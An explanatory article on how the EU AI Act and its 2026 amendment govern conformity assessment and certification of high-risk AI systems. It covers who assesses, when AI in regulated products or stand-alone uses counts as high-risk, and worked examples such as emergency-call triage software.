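# Certification of High-Stakes AI Systems: When the Law Requires It and How It Is Done

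## What certification of an AI system means and who carries it out

Conformity assessment means showing that a product or system meets its legal requirements. Sometimes the maker may do this alone. Certification is narrower and requires an independent body or a public authority to examine the system and issue a certificate or an approval. Lifts, pacemakers and airliners have gone through such procedures for decades, and legislators have begun to apply the same idea to artificial intelligence. In some settings, nobody may sell or use an AI system until someone has shown that it meets the requirements.

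The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, sets out the fullest procedure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The Act's assessment rules concern high-risk AI systems. Some are part of products that EU safety law already covers, and others are stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of the first kind, and software that sorts CVs or scores exams as examples of the second.

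The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. A hospital that buys diagnostic software is a deployer, and the company whose name is on the software is the provider, even if a contractor wrote the code. If the hospital commissions the software and runs it under its own name, the hospital is also the provider and must have the system assessed. The provider also sets the system's intended purpose, which is the use described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An assessor judges the system mainly against that purpose, but the provider must also address reasonably foreseeable misuse.

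### The EU product-safety chain

For AI, EU legislators adopted the model that already governs toys, lifts and medical devices. *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (European Commission, 2022) is the official manual for it. Under this model, the law sets requirements, standards bodies turn them into technical detail, and someone assesses the product. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark, and public authorities monitor the market afterwards.

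For a high-risk AI system, the specific requirements are in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, has them in full. In brief:

- Article 9, risk management: the provider identifies and reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, until the remaining risk is acceptable.
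- Article 10, data: the provider uses relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing, and checks it for harmful bias.
- Article 11, technical documentation: before release the provider draws up a file from which an assessor can judge compliance, and keeps it up to date.
- Article 12, record-keeping: the system automatically logs events for as long as it is in use.
- Article 13, transparency: deployers get clear instructions and enough information to interpret the output and use it properly.
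- Article 14, human oversight: people can monitor the system, disregard or override its output, and stop it.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system reaches an appropriate level of each and holds it over its lifetime.

None of these articles sets a minimum accuracy figure. Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 9 requires testing to use metrics and thresholds set beforehand and suited to the system's intended purpose. A provider and an authority could have a long dispute over what that means for a particular system, such as an exam-scoring program.

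Harmonised standards make it easier for a provider to show that its system meets the legal requirements. They are European technical standards that the Commission requests, in this case from the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must set out what it does instead in its quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its systems) and show conformity without the presumption.

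The system must be assessed before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The provider then draws up the EU declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for compliance, and keeps the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years. It puts the CE mark on the system or, where that is impossible, on the packaging or accompanying documents. For most uses in Annex III, it also registers the system in an EU database.

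The provider affixes the CE mark, though buyers easily mistake it for a seal from an authority. Many products carry the mark without any outside examination. If an outside assessor took part in the procedure, its identification number appears next to the mark, and looking for that number is the quickest way to tell whether one was involved.

Once products and systems are on sale, a public body called a market surveillance authority checks them and can order their withdrawal. It can demand the documentation and, where the provider controls them, the system's logs. Even without an order, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawal stops copies still in the supply chain from reaching customers, while recall applies to systems that deployers already have and, for software, can mean switching them off. If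 the provider did its own assessment, a surveillance check may be the first independent review of the evidence.

### Five kinds of assessment

People use the word "certification" loosely for several arrangements, some of which have no legal effect under the AI Act at all.

| Arrangement | Who acts | What they examine | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment ("internal control") | The provider | Its own system, documentation and quality management | The provider may declare conformity and affix the CE mark |
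| Certification by an independent body | A notified body | The provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation, or whatever the product's own safety law prescribes | A certificate that the provider needs before it may declare conformity |
| Approval by a public authority | A regulator | The system, or the product that contains it | Permission, without which sale or use is unlawful |
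| Management-system certificate (ISO/IEC 42001) | An accredited certification body | How an organisation manages its AI work | None under the AI Act |
| Voluntary audit | Whomever the client hires | Whatever the contract covers | None of its own |

Under the Act, providers assess their own systems for seven of the eight groups of uses in Annex III, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. They follow a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside assessor. CV-sorting software is in one of these seven groups, so a CE mark on such a tool reflects the provider's own assessment. That assessment has the same legal weight as a certificate would. It gives access to the same market, and the provider is responsible for it in the same way.

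The eighth group is biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces. These may need to be assessed by a notified body, an independent assessor that an EU member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The provider can usually choose any notified body, which is convenient but gives the assessor a commercial reason to keep its customers happy. AI in a regulated product follows the procedure in that product's own safety law, and Articles 9 to 15 become part of that procedure. The maker of a surgical robot can therefore expect one combined assessment. In all these cases, the provider remains responsible even if a notified body issues a certificate, because the provider signs the declaration.

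When a public authority does the examining, the provider usually cannot choose its examiner. Aviation works this way, and the AI Act leaves that sector's existing authorities and procedures in place. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but without interfering with how aviation regulators certify. The Act also makes the market surveillance authority the notified body for biometric systems that need an outside assessment and are meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions.

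ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, causes the most confusion because it does lead to a third-party certificate. ISACA's *ISO/IEC 42001 and EU AI Act*, from an association of IT audit and governance professionals, says the standard covers policy, leadership, risk methodology, operations, performance evaluation and continual improvement. According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the assessment is of the management system. SureCloud's *EU AI Act vs ISO 42001*, a software vendor's explainer, adds that accredited certification bodies award the certificate after an audit and that no regulator requires one.

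The certificate is evidence that a company has sensible procedures. It does not certify an AI system, so a company could hold it and still sell a system that is too inaccurate for its purpose. Much of the paperwork will be useful again for the quality management system that the AI Act requires, but the certificate brings no presumption of conformity with the Act.

Voluntary audits are harder to describe because they have no fixed form. A company might hire a consultancy to look for bias in a hiring tool, or a security firm to attack a chatbot, and the contract settles how much access the auditors get and whether anyone else ever reads the report. An audit cannot replace the procedure in Article 43, although the provider can add the findings to its technical documentation. It may still be the more searching examination of the two. Auditors who can run the model on their own data may find faults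 that a reviewer of documents would miss. (Some laws outside the EU make audits compulsory, and then the label "voluntary" no longer fits.)

### Who designates the assessors

EU law also provides for checks on the bodies that issue certificates, because a certificate's reliability depends on the body that issued it. Each member state has a notifying authority, which assesses bodies that apply to issue certificates, designates the suitable ones, notifies the Commission and the other member states of them, and monitors them afterwards. A member state may leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body, which attests the competence of laboratories, inspectors and certifiers.

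Accreditation is a finding that a body is technically competent to do a certain kind of work, while designation gives it the power to issue certificates that count under a particular law. Firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 need only accreditation, which is another reason their certificates do not count under Article 43.

A designation under the AI Act is also limited in scope. The 2026 amendment introduced a list of codes that define the limits. One set of codes refers to the product law concerned, another to biometric systems, and a third, which authorities can combine with either, to the underlying AI technology. If the codes work as intended, a body that knows medical devices well but has no experience with a given type of model should not end up assessing that type.

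Many of the likely assessors already hold a designation under a product-safety law. They may temporarily assess AI in those products, provided that an authority has checked them against some of the AI Act's criteria. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a non-profit's readable copy of the amendment, reproduces the new rules on applications. A body designated under several product laws applies only once for designation under the AI Act, and where the product law allows it, a single application covers designation under both that law and the AI Act.

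The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model (such as a large language model), with several exceptions. It also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms. If one of these systems is high-risk and needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment. The Commission must have a notified body do the work on its behalf, and the provider pays the body's costs.

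### When the rules apply

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached an informal agreement in December 2023 and signed the Act on 13 June 2024, according to the chronology at European Sources Online. It appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules were to apply in stages, and the rules for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products.

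The amending regulation, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. Parliament voted for it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council agreed on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, a delay of sixteen months, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, a delay of twelve months.

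In the regulation's preamble, the legislators attribute the delay to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities and the conformity assessment framework, which together made compliance more expensive than expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and that CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, took effect only on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

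For biometric systems, the delays in issuing standards and setting up notifying authorities compounded each other. A provider may assess such a system itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body, which a member state cannot designate without a working notifying authority. Providers in the other seven groups did not need an outside assessor, so they could still complete their assessments, though the missing standards left them unsure what would be enough to comply and probably caused some wasted work.

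As of December 2026, no provider yet has to put a high-risk system through the Act's assessment. Many systems will remain exempt for some time after the new dates. In general, a provider that has lawfully placed at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date may keep selling identical units without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. A company that releases a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 could therefore leave it unassessed for years, while a competitor that releases a similar tool a few weeks later must have it assessed before release.

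## When AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, AI can count as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(2) covers the stand-alone uses in Annex III, and Article 6(1) covers AI that belongs to a product with its own EU safety law, such as a lift or a toy. Software is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it is an AI system, it is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that product must undergo third-party conformity assessment.

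The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, is the most detailed guide to these questions. The draft is not legally binding and predates the July amendment, so the amended Act prevails wherever the two differ.

### Is it an AI system, and what is it for?

Under Article 3(1), an AI system is machine-based, works with some autonomy, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A lift controller that only carries out rules its engineers wrote would normally fall outside this definition. The definition does cover some techniques other than machine learning, such as expert systems. The 2026 amendment gives them their own code in the list that limits what each notified body may assess, and they would not need one if they were not AI systems.

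The provider classifies its own system, and market surveillance authorities can check the result. The classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which includes the context and conditions of use as well as the task. In the draft, the European Commission considers that a provider that presents a system as suitable for all sorts of contexts, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, intends those uses too, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other material contradicts it. Suppose a company sells a general vision model to factories under a contract that forbids safety uses, but its brochure shows the model stopping a robot arm as a worker steps forward. The Commission would count stopping the arm as part of the intended purpose.

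The brochure makes that case easy, because the Act names promotional material as evidence of intended purpose. The case is harder if the provider never mentioned robots. The Act distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the provider could object that the Commission is treating a foreseeable use as an intended one. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding answer.

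A customer can also change the classification. Under Article 25(1), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. The original provider must then give the new provider documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

### Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one?

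Annex I lists laws, so a maker has to check whether one of them covers its product. The laws cover toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, machinery, cars and aircraft, among other things. The list of laws is exhaustive, and the AI Act doesn't extend any of them to new products. Household goods count in the same way as industrial ones.

An AI system is itself the product if it goes on the market independently, has its own intended purpose, and falls directly under one of the listed laws. The Machinery Regulation, for instance, treats certain software this way. Otherwise, the AI must be a safety component of the product. This can include AI supplied separately from the product, as a software update, an add-on or a remote service.

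Article 3(14) defines a safety component by two alternative tests:

- The component fulfils a safety function. Under a sentence added in 2026, it does so if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property.
- The component's failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

Some product laws have their own definition of a safety component, but only the AI Act's definition counts for this classification.

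The provider has considerable control over the first test, because it writes the instructions and sales material that establish the system's purpose. It has much less control over the second, which relies on the system's architecture and an analysis of how the system can fail and with what effects. In the draft, the European Commission counts false alarms, missed detections, late outputs and gradual drift as failures, as well as outright breakdown. The danger must be more than theoretical. Serious psychological harm counts as danger, but inconvenience and purely financial loss do not.

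The Commission's examples show how the tests work:

| AI system | Meant to reduce a safety risk? | What a failure could cause | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system that stops or slows a robot when a person enters its cell | Yes | Injury | Yes |
| Lift-door timing and obstacle detection | Perhaps not; the aim may be efficient operation | Injury | Yes |
| Combustion optimiser in a household gas appliance | No; the aim is energy efficiency | Carbon monoxide, explosion or fire, depending on the design | Yes, if the design allows such a failure |
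| Heating scheduler that learns household habits | No | Discomfort or higher bills | No |
| Smart thermostat | Usually not | Usually discomfort or higher bills | Usually not |
| Music recommender in a connected toy | No | Nothing dangerous | No |

The combustion optimiser and the heating scheduler both save energy, but the optimiser affects how the gas burns, while the scheduler only plans when the heating runs. The Commission's answer on the optimiser also depends on the rest of the appliance. A maker could presumably keep the optimiser out of the definition by fitting an independent device that can shut off the gas regardless of what the software does, if the maker can show that no failure of the optimiser gets past that device.

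The lift example illustrates the second test well, because the doors can injure someone whether or not the provider had safety in mind. It is a little odd, though, since the only apparent reason to detect obstacles in a closing door is to avoid hitting them. The first test alone is enough for the robot cell.

The thermostat's classification is less certain than the table suggests. The Commission would classify a thermostat as a safety component if its failure could do more than make people uncomfortable, and it expects makers to consider foreseeable conditions of use, particularly for children and vulnerable people. Thermostats are sold for ordinary homes, where many frail people live, and one that turns the heating off in January could make them ill.

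### Are convenience functions really exempt?

Legislators worried that the old definition of a safety component was unclear and would make too many systems high-risk, according to the preamble in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendment. They therefore added three paragraphs to Article 6. Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) then brings back any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. (Article 6(1c) concerns the third question, on outside assessment.)

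For dangers to people, the exclusion in Article 6(1a) seems to change nothing. The combustion optimiser would be exempt as performance optimisation, except that its failure could poison the household, which brings it back under Article 6(1b). The heating scheduler stays exempt, but it would not be a safety component even without the exclusion, because it has no safety function and its failure is harmless. The same holds for any other system. Article 6(1a) may still reassure the maker of a plainly harmless feature, who can point to it instead of arguing from the definition of a safety component.

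A component whose failure endangers only property may not count as high-risk. Article 3(14) covers dangers to "persons or property", whereas Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety". For example, if a thermostat fails in an empty holiday home during a frost, the pipes may burst without hurting anyone. The thermostat is a safety component under the second test in Article 3(14), but Article 6(1a) excludes it as a convenience function, and Article 6(1b), read literally, does not reverse that exclusion.

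An authority could dispute that reading by arguing that a function whose failure can wreck a house is related to safety, so Article 6(1a) does not apply. It could also cite the preamble, which describes systems that may harm "persons or property" as the proper target of the definition. The literal reading is better for the maker, but I would not expect a careful maker to rely on it until a court or the Commission has addressed the point.

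The wording also differs on how likely the danger must be. Article 6(1b) applies where a failure "would" endanger health and safety, while the Commission's draft uses "could". A maker whose product has a rare but serious failure mode will prefer "would". The difference may be small in practice, since the Commission also requires more than a theoretical possibility.

### Must the product undergo third-party assessment?

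A safety component is high-risk only if the product it belongs to must undergo third-party conformity assessment under its own safety law. These laws typically let makers choose among standard procedures, called modules. Module A is internal control, which the Commission's Blue Guide describes as suitable for simple, low-risk products. If the product law lets a maker use Module A without conditions, the AI in the product is not high-risk under Article 6(1), even if it is a safety component. If the law requires assessment by a notified body, the third-party condition is met.

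Under the EU's 2025 Toy Safety Regulation, makers of certain toys may assess the toys themselves, a procedure called internal control, only if they have applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they need a third-party assessment by a notified body. A maker that may use internal control might argue that its toy is not "required" to undergo third-party assessment and so cannot be high-risk.

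The toy law's preamble rejects this argument, stating that the maker's choice of procedure "should not affect the classification". The European Commission applies the same reasoning to other products. It considers whether the law requires stricter scrutiny of the product before sale, and it treats self-assessment that is conditional on standards as a form of such scrutiny. If the choice of procedure determined the classification, makers could in effect choose their own risk category.

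The amended Article 43(3) fits this reading. It leaves the choice of procedure to the maker and makes clear that an AI safety component does not by itself require a notified body. But a maker that wants to assess its own product must now apply the standards for toys and also harmonised standards (or substitute specifications from the Commission) that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. A toy can therefore be high-risk and still be sold without outside assessment. This rule would have little effect if toys with a self-assessment option weren't high-risk, which is a good reason to prefer the Commission's reading to the literal one.

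Nobody could use this option yet. According to the European Parliament's research service, the only standard published for high-risk systems by 21 October 2026 was the one on quality management, which is not among the requirements that a self-assessing toy maker must cover with standards. Unless the other standards or substitute specifications are ready by August 2028, when the rules for products start to apply, these makers will need a notified body.

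The new Article 6(1c) narrows the third question. If a product needs an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals, that assessment does not make its AI high-risk. The Commission's draft dealt with radio risks under the definition of a safety component, whereas the legislators dealt with them under the assessment condition.

This probably puts many smart thermostats outside Article 6(1), even if their failure could make someone ill. The Radio Equipment Directive lets manufacturers use internal control to assess a device's safety, even if they haven't applied harmonised standards. Any notified body would then be involved for other reasons, which no longer count. The answer could change if a stricter product law also applies to the thermostat.

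### Sections A and B of Annex I

The maker of a high-risk system finds the requirements in different places depending on which section of Annex I lists the product's law. If that law is in Section A, which includes the laws on toys, lifts and medical devices, Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act apply directly.

Section B includes the laws on cars, aircraft and railways. Article 6(1) still classifies AI in these products as high-risk, but the only other parts of the Act that apply to them are an article on testing in real-world conditions and a group of closing provisions, most of which amend other laws. Makers must meet the requirements for high-risk AI only once the EU writes them into the rules for their sector, so the classification has almost no practical effect until then.

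The direct route through Section A may also become less demanding. The amendment added Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit particular duties for products whose own law already gives equivalent or better protection, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. By 2 August 2027, a year before the high-risk rules start to apply to products, the Commission must specify which systems and duties this covers. Until it does, a lift maker cannot be sure which of the Act's duties it will have to meet.

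### Moving machinery to Section B

The July amendment moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. For example, Article 6(1) still determines whether the camera system in the robot cell is high-risk, but the system's maker will now find the AI requirements in machinery law.

The Machinery Regulation does not yet contain the full set of AI requirements. The Commission must add the missing ones through delegated acts, which are rules that it writes and that Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must also provide a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards for machinery appear, a maker that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards will be presumed to meet the new machinery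 requirements.

This is a firmer duty than the one for aviation, where the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online guide to the amendment, describes the protection as "relocated" rather than dropped. That describes the plan fairly, but for now the protection is no longer in one law and not yet fully in the other.

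In the preamble, the legislators justify the move by saying that the two laws might overlap, that machinery has a "specific nature", and that makers of AI-enabled machines need a simpler framework. The move would give makers one law to follow and let the people who write its AI requirements fit them to machines such as presses and robot arms.

The same preamble also contains the best argument against the move. A few paragraphs earlier, the legislators state that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", because it deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. They add that makers can already include AI risk and quality management in the systems they run under product law. If so, the overlap was smaller than the move implies. The legislators also do not explain how machinery differs from lifts or pressure equipment, which stay in Section A.

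Timing is a further risk. The legislators' main safeguard against a "legal gap" is a deadline, and the EU has a poor record of meeting deadlines for AI standards. If the delegated acts come late, or if Parliament or the Council blocks them, makers of high-risk machinery could have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements in August 2028, instead of the fuller set the AI Act would have imposed.

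The content may be narrower too. The Commission is to add "health and safety requirements", whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. The list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers. An employer that runs an AI-controlled press will therefore not owe those duties under the AI Act merely because the press has a high-risk safety component, and the Commission has no instruction to recreate them in machinery law. Other workplace safety law still applies, but nobody has yet shown that it imposes equivalent duties.

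The move seems to make the rules modestly simpler while leaving makers and workers with two years of uncertainty. Good delegated acts, adopted early, would resolve most of the objections.

### Where the Commission's guidelines stand

The Commission was supposed to publish its classification guidelines by February 2026, but it missed that date and released a draft on 19 May (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). It opened a consultation on the draft the same day, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Commission's plan, reproduced in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, was to produce the guidelines during 2026.

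There is no sign of a final version as of early December. The Commission has committed to consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, before it adopts one. The Board met on 18 November, but the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) does not list the guidelines among the topics discussed. The next meeting is due in early March. The Commission could perhaps consult the Board between meetings, but adoption before the end of the year looks unlikely.

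The Commission's May draft has not been finalised and predates the July law. It quotes the old definition of a safety component, which lacks the new sentence on safety functions, but the Commission had already interpreted the term in the same way, so the draft's examples for the two tests should still be valid. The draft does not discuss Articles 6(1a) to 6(1c) or the new route by which AI requirements will apply to machinery, and the Commission will have to revise it on both points. Makers of convenience features that pose a risk to property have the most to gain from a clear answer.

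## When a stand-alone AI system counts as high-risk

An AI system that isn't part of a regulated product is still high-risk under Article 6(2) of the AI Act if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. The annex groups these uses into eight areas.

| Point | Area | Listed uses, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biometrics | Identifying people remotely; sorting them by sensitive traits; recognising emotions |
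| 2 | Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| 3 | Education and training | Admission and placement; grading; judging what level of education suits someone; spotting cheating in tests |
| 4 | Employment | Recruitment; decisions on promotion, dismissal and tasks; monitoring of workers |
| 5 | Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits; credit scoring; pricing of life and health insurance; emergency calls, dispatch and triage |
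| 6 | Law enforcement | Predicting who will offend or become a victim; lie detection; weighing evidence; profiling in investigations |
| 7 | Migration, asylum and borders | Lie detection; risk assessment of travellers; examining applications; identifying people |
| 8 | Justice and democracy | Helping judges establish facts and apply the law; influencing elections or votes |

A system can be used in one of these areas without being high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a university chatbot that answers questions about admission requirements. The chatbot is used in education, but it does not influence who gets in.

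A system on the high-risk list stays on it even if a person makes the final decision. The Commission reasons that human involvement does not change the system's purpose, and that Article 14 requires human oversight of every high-risk system anyway. *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), from the law firm Freshfields, counts this among the most significant clarifications in the draft.

Most of the listed uses affect someone's prospects of getting something, such as a job, a loan or a visa. The list also covers critical infrastructure and emergency calls, where a failure can kill people or cut off services they depend on.

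### Critical infrastructure

Legislators included point 2 because one failure could endanger many lives at once and disrupt ordinary economic and social life. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, sets out three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The provider intends the AI system as a safety component.
- The system helps to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
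- The organisation that uses it is a "critical entity", which means that a member state has identified it as one under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

The last condition makes the classification depend on the customer. The same pressure-monitoring software could be high-risk at a large waterworks but not at a small one. The provider may not know whether a customer is a critical entity, since critical entities need not tell their suppliers. The European Commission suggests that providers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, or that operators can require compliance in their tenders without saying why. A provider that markets its software to waterworks in general should probably assume that some of them are critical entities.

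For infrastructure, the draft also counts a system as a safety component only if it has a safety function and directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. A system does not qualify merely because its failure would be dangerous. The Commission lists six safety functions: detecting dangerous situations, detecting the need for maintenance, preventing harm, limiting it, mitigating its consequences, and supervising another safety system.

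This leaves out a good deal of software that infrastructure operators rely on:

- tools used solely for cybersecurity, such as one that searches a grid's network traffic for intruders;
- systems that only inform, support or optimise, such as forecasts of electricity demand;
- components meant solely to prevent non-physical harm, or damage caused by third parties;
- AI in the specifically nuclear parts of a power station.

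The exclusion for cybersecurity follows the Act's preamble, which separates cybersecurity components from safety components. It doesn't cover a tool that also has a direct safety role. The exclusion is still uncomfortable, because if a detection tool fails, an attacker may be able to shut down a power grid.

The Commission also considers whether a backup would prevent the harm. This seems to be why it does not classify a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines as high-risk, even though detecting the need for maintenance is one of the Commission's six safety functions. The pipeline's existing safety systems would keep working without the tool.

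Other examples are harder to reconcile, and a provider with a similar product will find one to support either answer. The Commission includes software that detects anomalies in an electricity grid to support decisions about stability or shutdown, but excludes software that detects anomalies for an operator to check, although a person decides in both cases. It includes cameras and radar that guard the perimeter of an electricity site, although intruders are presumably third parties. It also includes a translation tool that helps transport staff talk to drivers, which looks like the kind of supportive system it says it excludes.

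The July amendment creates another difficulty. One of the Commission's excluded systems forecasts grid imbalances. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but sees no direct link between the system and potential harm. But the new Article 6(1b) requires only that a failure would endanger health and safety, not that the link be direct. It is an exception to a paragraph that applies to the whole Act, and so presumably to infrastructure too.

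A long power cut could endanger someone who depends on a ventilator at home. The provider could reply that a bad forecast alone would not cause an outage, because the grid has reserves. That may well be true, but the provider would have to show it with evidence about the grid and could no longer rely on describing the system as a forecasting tool.

### Emergency calls, dispatch and triage

Point 5(d) covers AI systems that evaluate or classify emergency calls, dispatch first responders or set priorities among them, or triage emergency patients. It has no critical-entity condition, and the system need not be a safety component.

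The Act does not define an emergency call, so the European Commission draws on EU telecoms law, which also covers text and video messages to an emergency answering point. First responders include police, firefighters and ambulance crews, and may include search and rescue teams.

The Commission applies point 5(d) to systems that only advise. One of its examples is a system that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency while a call-taker talks to the caller. Another sorts the calls still waiting for an answer. Both are high-risk, even though a person makes the decisions. Software that models how a wildfire may spread is outside point 5(d), unless it also triggers the dispatch of crews or recommends where to send them.

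A fuller example is a company that sells software to a regional control room, run by a public authority, that answers calls to 112, the European emergency number. The software transcribes each call, estimates how urgent the emergency is, and ranks the open cases. A dispatcher sees the ranking on a screen and can change it before sending an ambulance, fire engine or police car. The company is the provider and the control room is the deployer. An ambulance may arrive too late if the software ranks a heart attack too low, and ranking too many minor calls high ties up vehicles that other callers need.

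This software is high-risk under point 5(d). If it is also a medical device, Article 6(1) may apply as well. The company cannot rely indefinitely on the general exemption for older systems, because the amended Article 111, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030.

### The filter in Article 6(3)

Some systems have a use that appears in Annex III but play only a minor part in it. Article 6(3) exempts them, and the Commission calls this exemption the filter. The text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page requires that the system pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions:

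- (a) It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data or detecting duplicate files. Scoring and ranking are not narrow procedural tasks in the Commission's view, because they involve a judgement about the material.
- (b) It improves the result of work that a person has already completed. It may flag contradictions in a finished report, but it must not produce a materially different result or change the position of the people affected.
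- (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, as when a school checks whether a teacher has graded inconsistently. The person must have completed the assessment first, and the system's findings must not replace or influence it without proper human review.
- (d) It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching. It may supply general information, such as the relevant legal provisions, but not a recommendation on the particular case.

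In the draft, the European Commission applies no separate test of how dangerous the system is, but it reads the four conditions narrowly because the filter is an exception to rules that protect people's rights. The filter does not apply to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). McCann FitzGerald point out that it will also rarely exempt infrastructure systems, because a system that directly protects a power grid does more than a minor supporting task.

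A system whose use is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The European Commission gives the example of software that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. It could be exempt under condition (c), but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

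A provider also cannot avoid high-risk classification by dividing a system into small parts, at least on the Commission's reading. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as one system, and none of the parts can use the filter. This includes AI agents that work together. A part can stay exempt only if it is separable and doesn't feed into the output that influences the decision.

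Article 6 does not expressly address splitting a system into steps, so a provider could contest this in court. Its case would be weak because almost any ranking system consists of steps that look procedural when considered separately.

### Three versions of the emergency-call software

Suppose the company also offers simpler versions of its product. One only transcribes calls, and another only warns the call-taker if the address is incomplete.

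| Version | Is the use in point 5(d)? | Result | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribes calls | No, it does not evaluate or classify them | Not high-risk | Marking words because they suggest a serious emergency, or feeding the text to the ranking software |
| Flags missing address fields | Doubtful | Not high-risk; if the use is on the list, condition (a) should exempt it | Moving calls with incomplete addresses down the queue |
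| Ranks urgency | Yes | High-risk | Removing the ranking; requiring a dispatcher to approve it is not enough |

The transcriber has the clearest support in the draft, where the European Commission places a very similar tool outside point 5(d). But that tool also picks out keywords, and elsewhere in the draft the Commission treats a system as high-risk partly because it detects keywords that might indicate a medical emergency. The difference seems to be what the keywords are for. Picking out a street name saves the call-taker from asking again, whereas showing "not breathing" in red suggests how serious the call is. A company that wants to stay clearly outside the rules would be safer selling a plain transcript.

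It is less certain whether the address checker is high-risk. The checker in this example reads the transcript and infers whether the caller has given a usable location, because a fixed rule that looks for an empty box would not normally be an AI system. The closest example in the draft is software that flags incomplete forms so that staff can return them to the applicant, which the Commission would exempt as a narrow procedural task.

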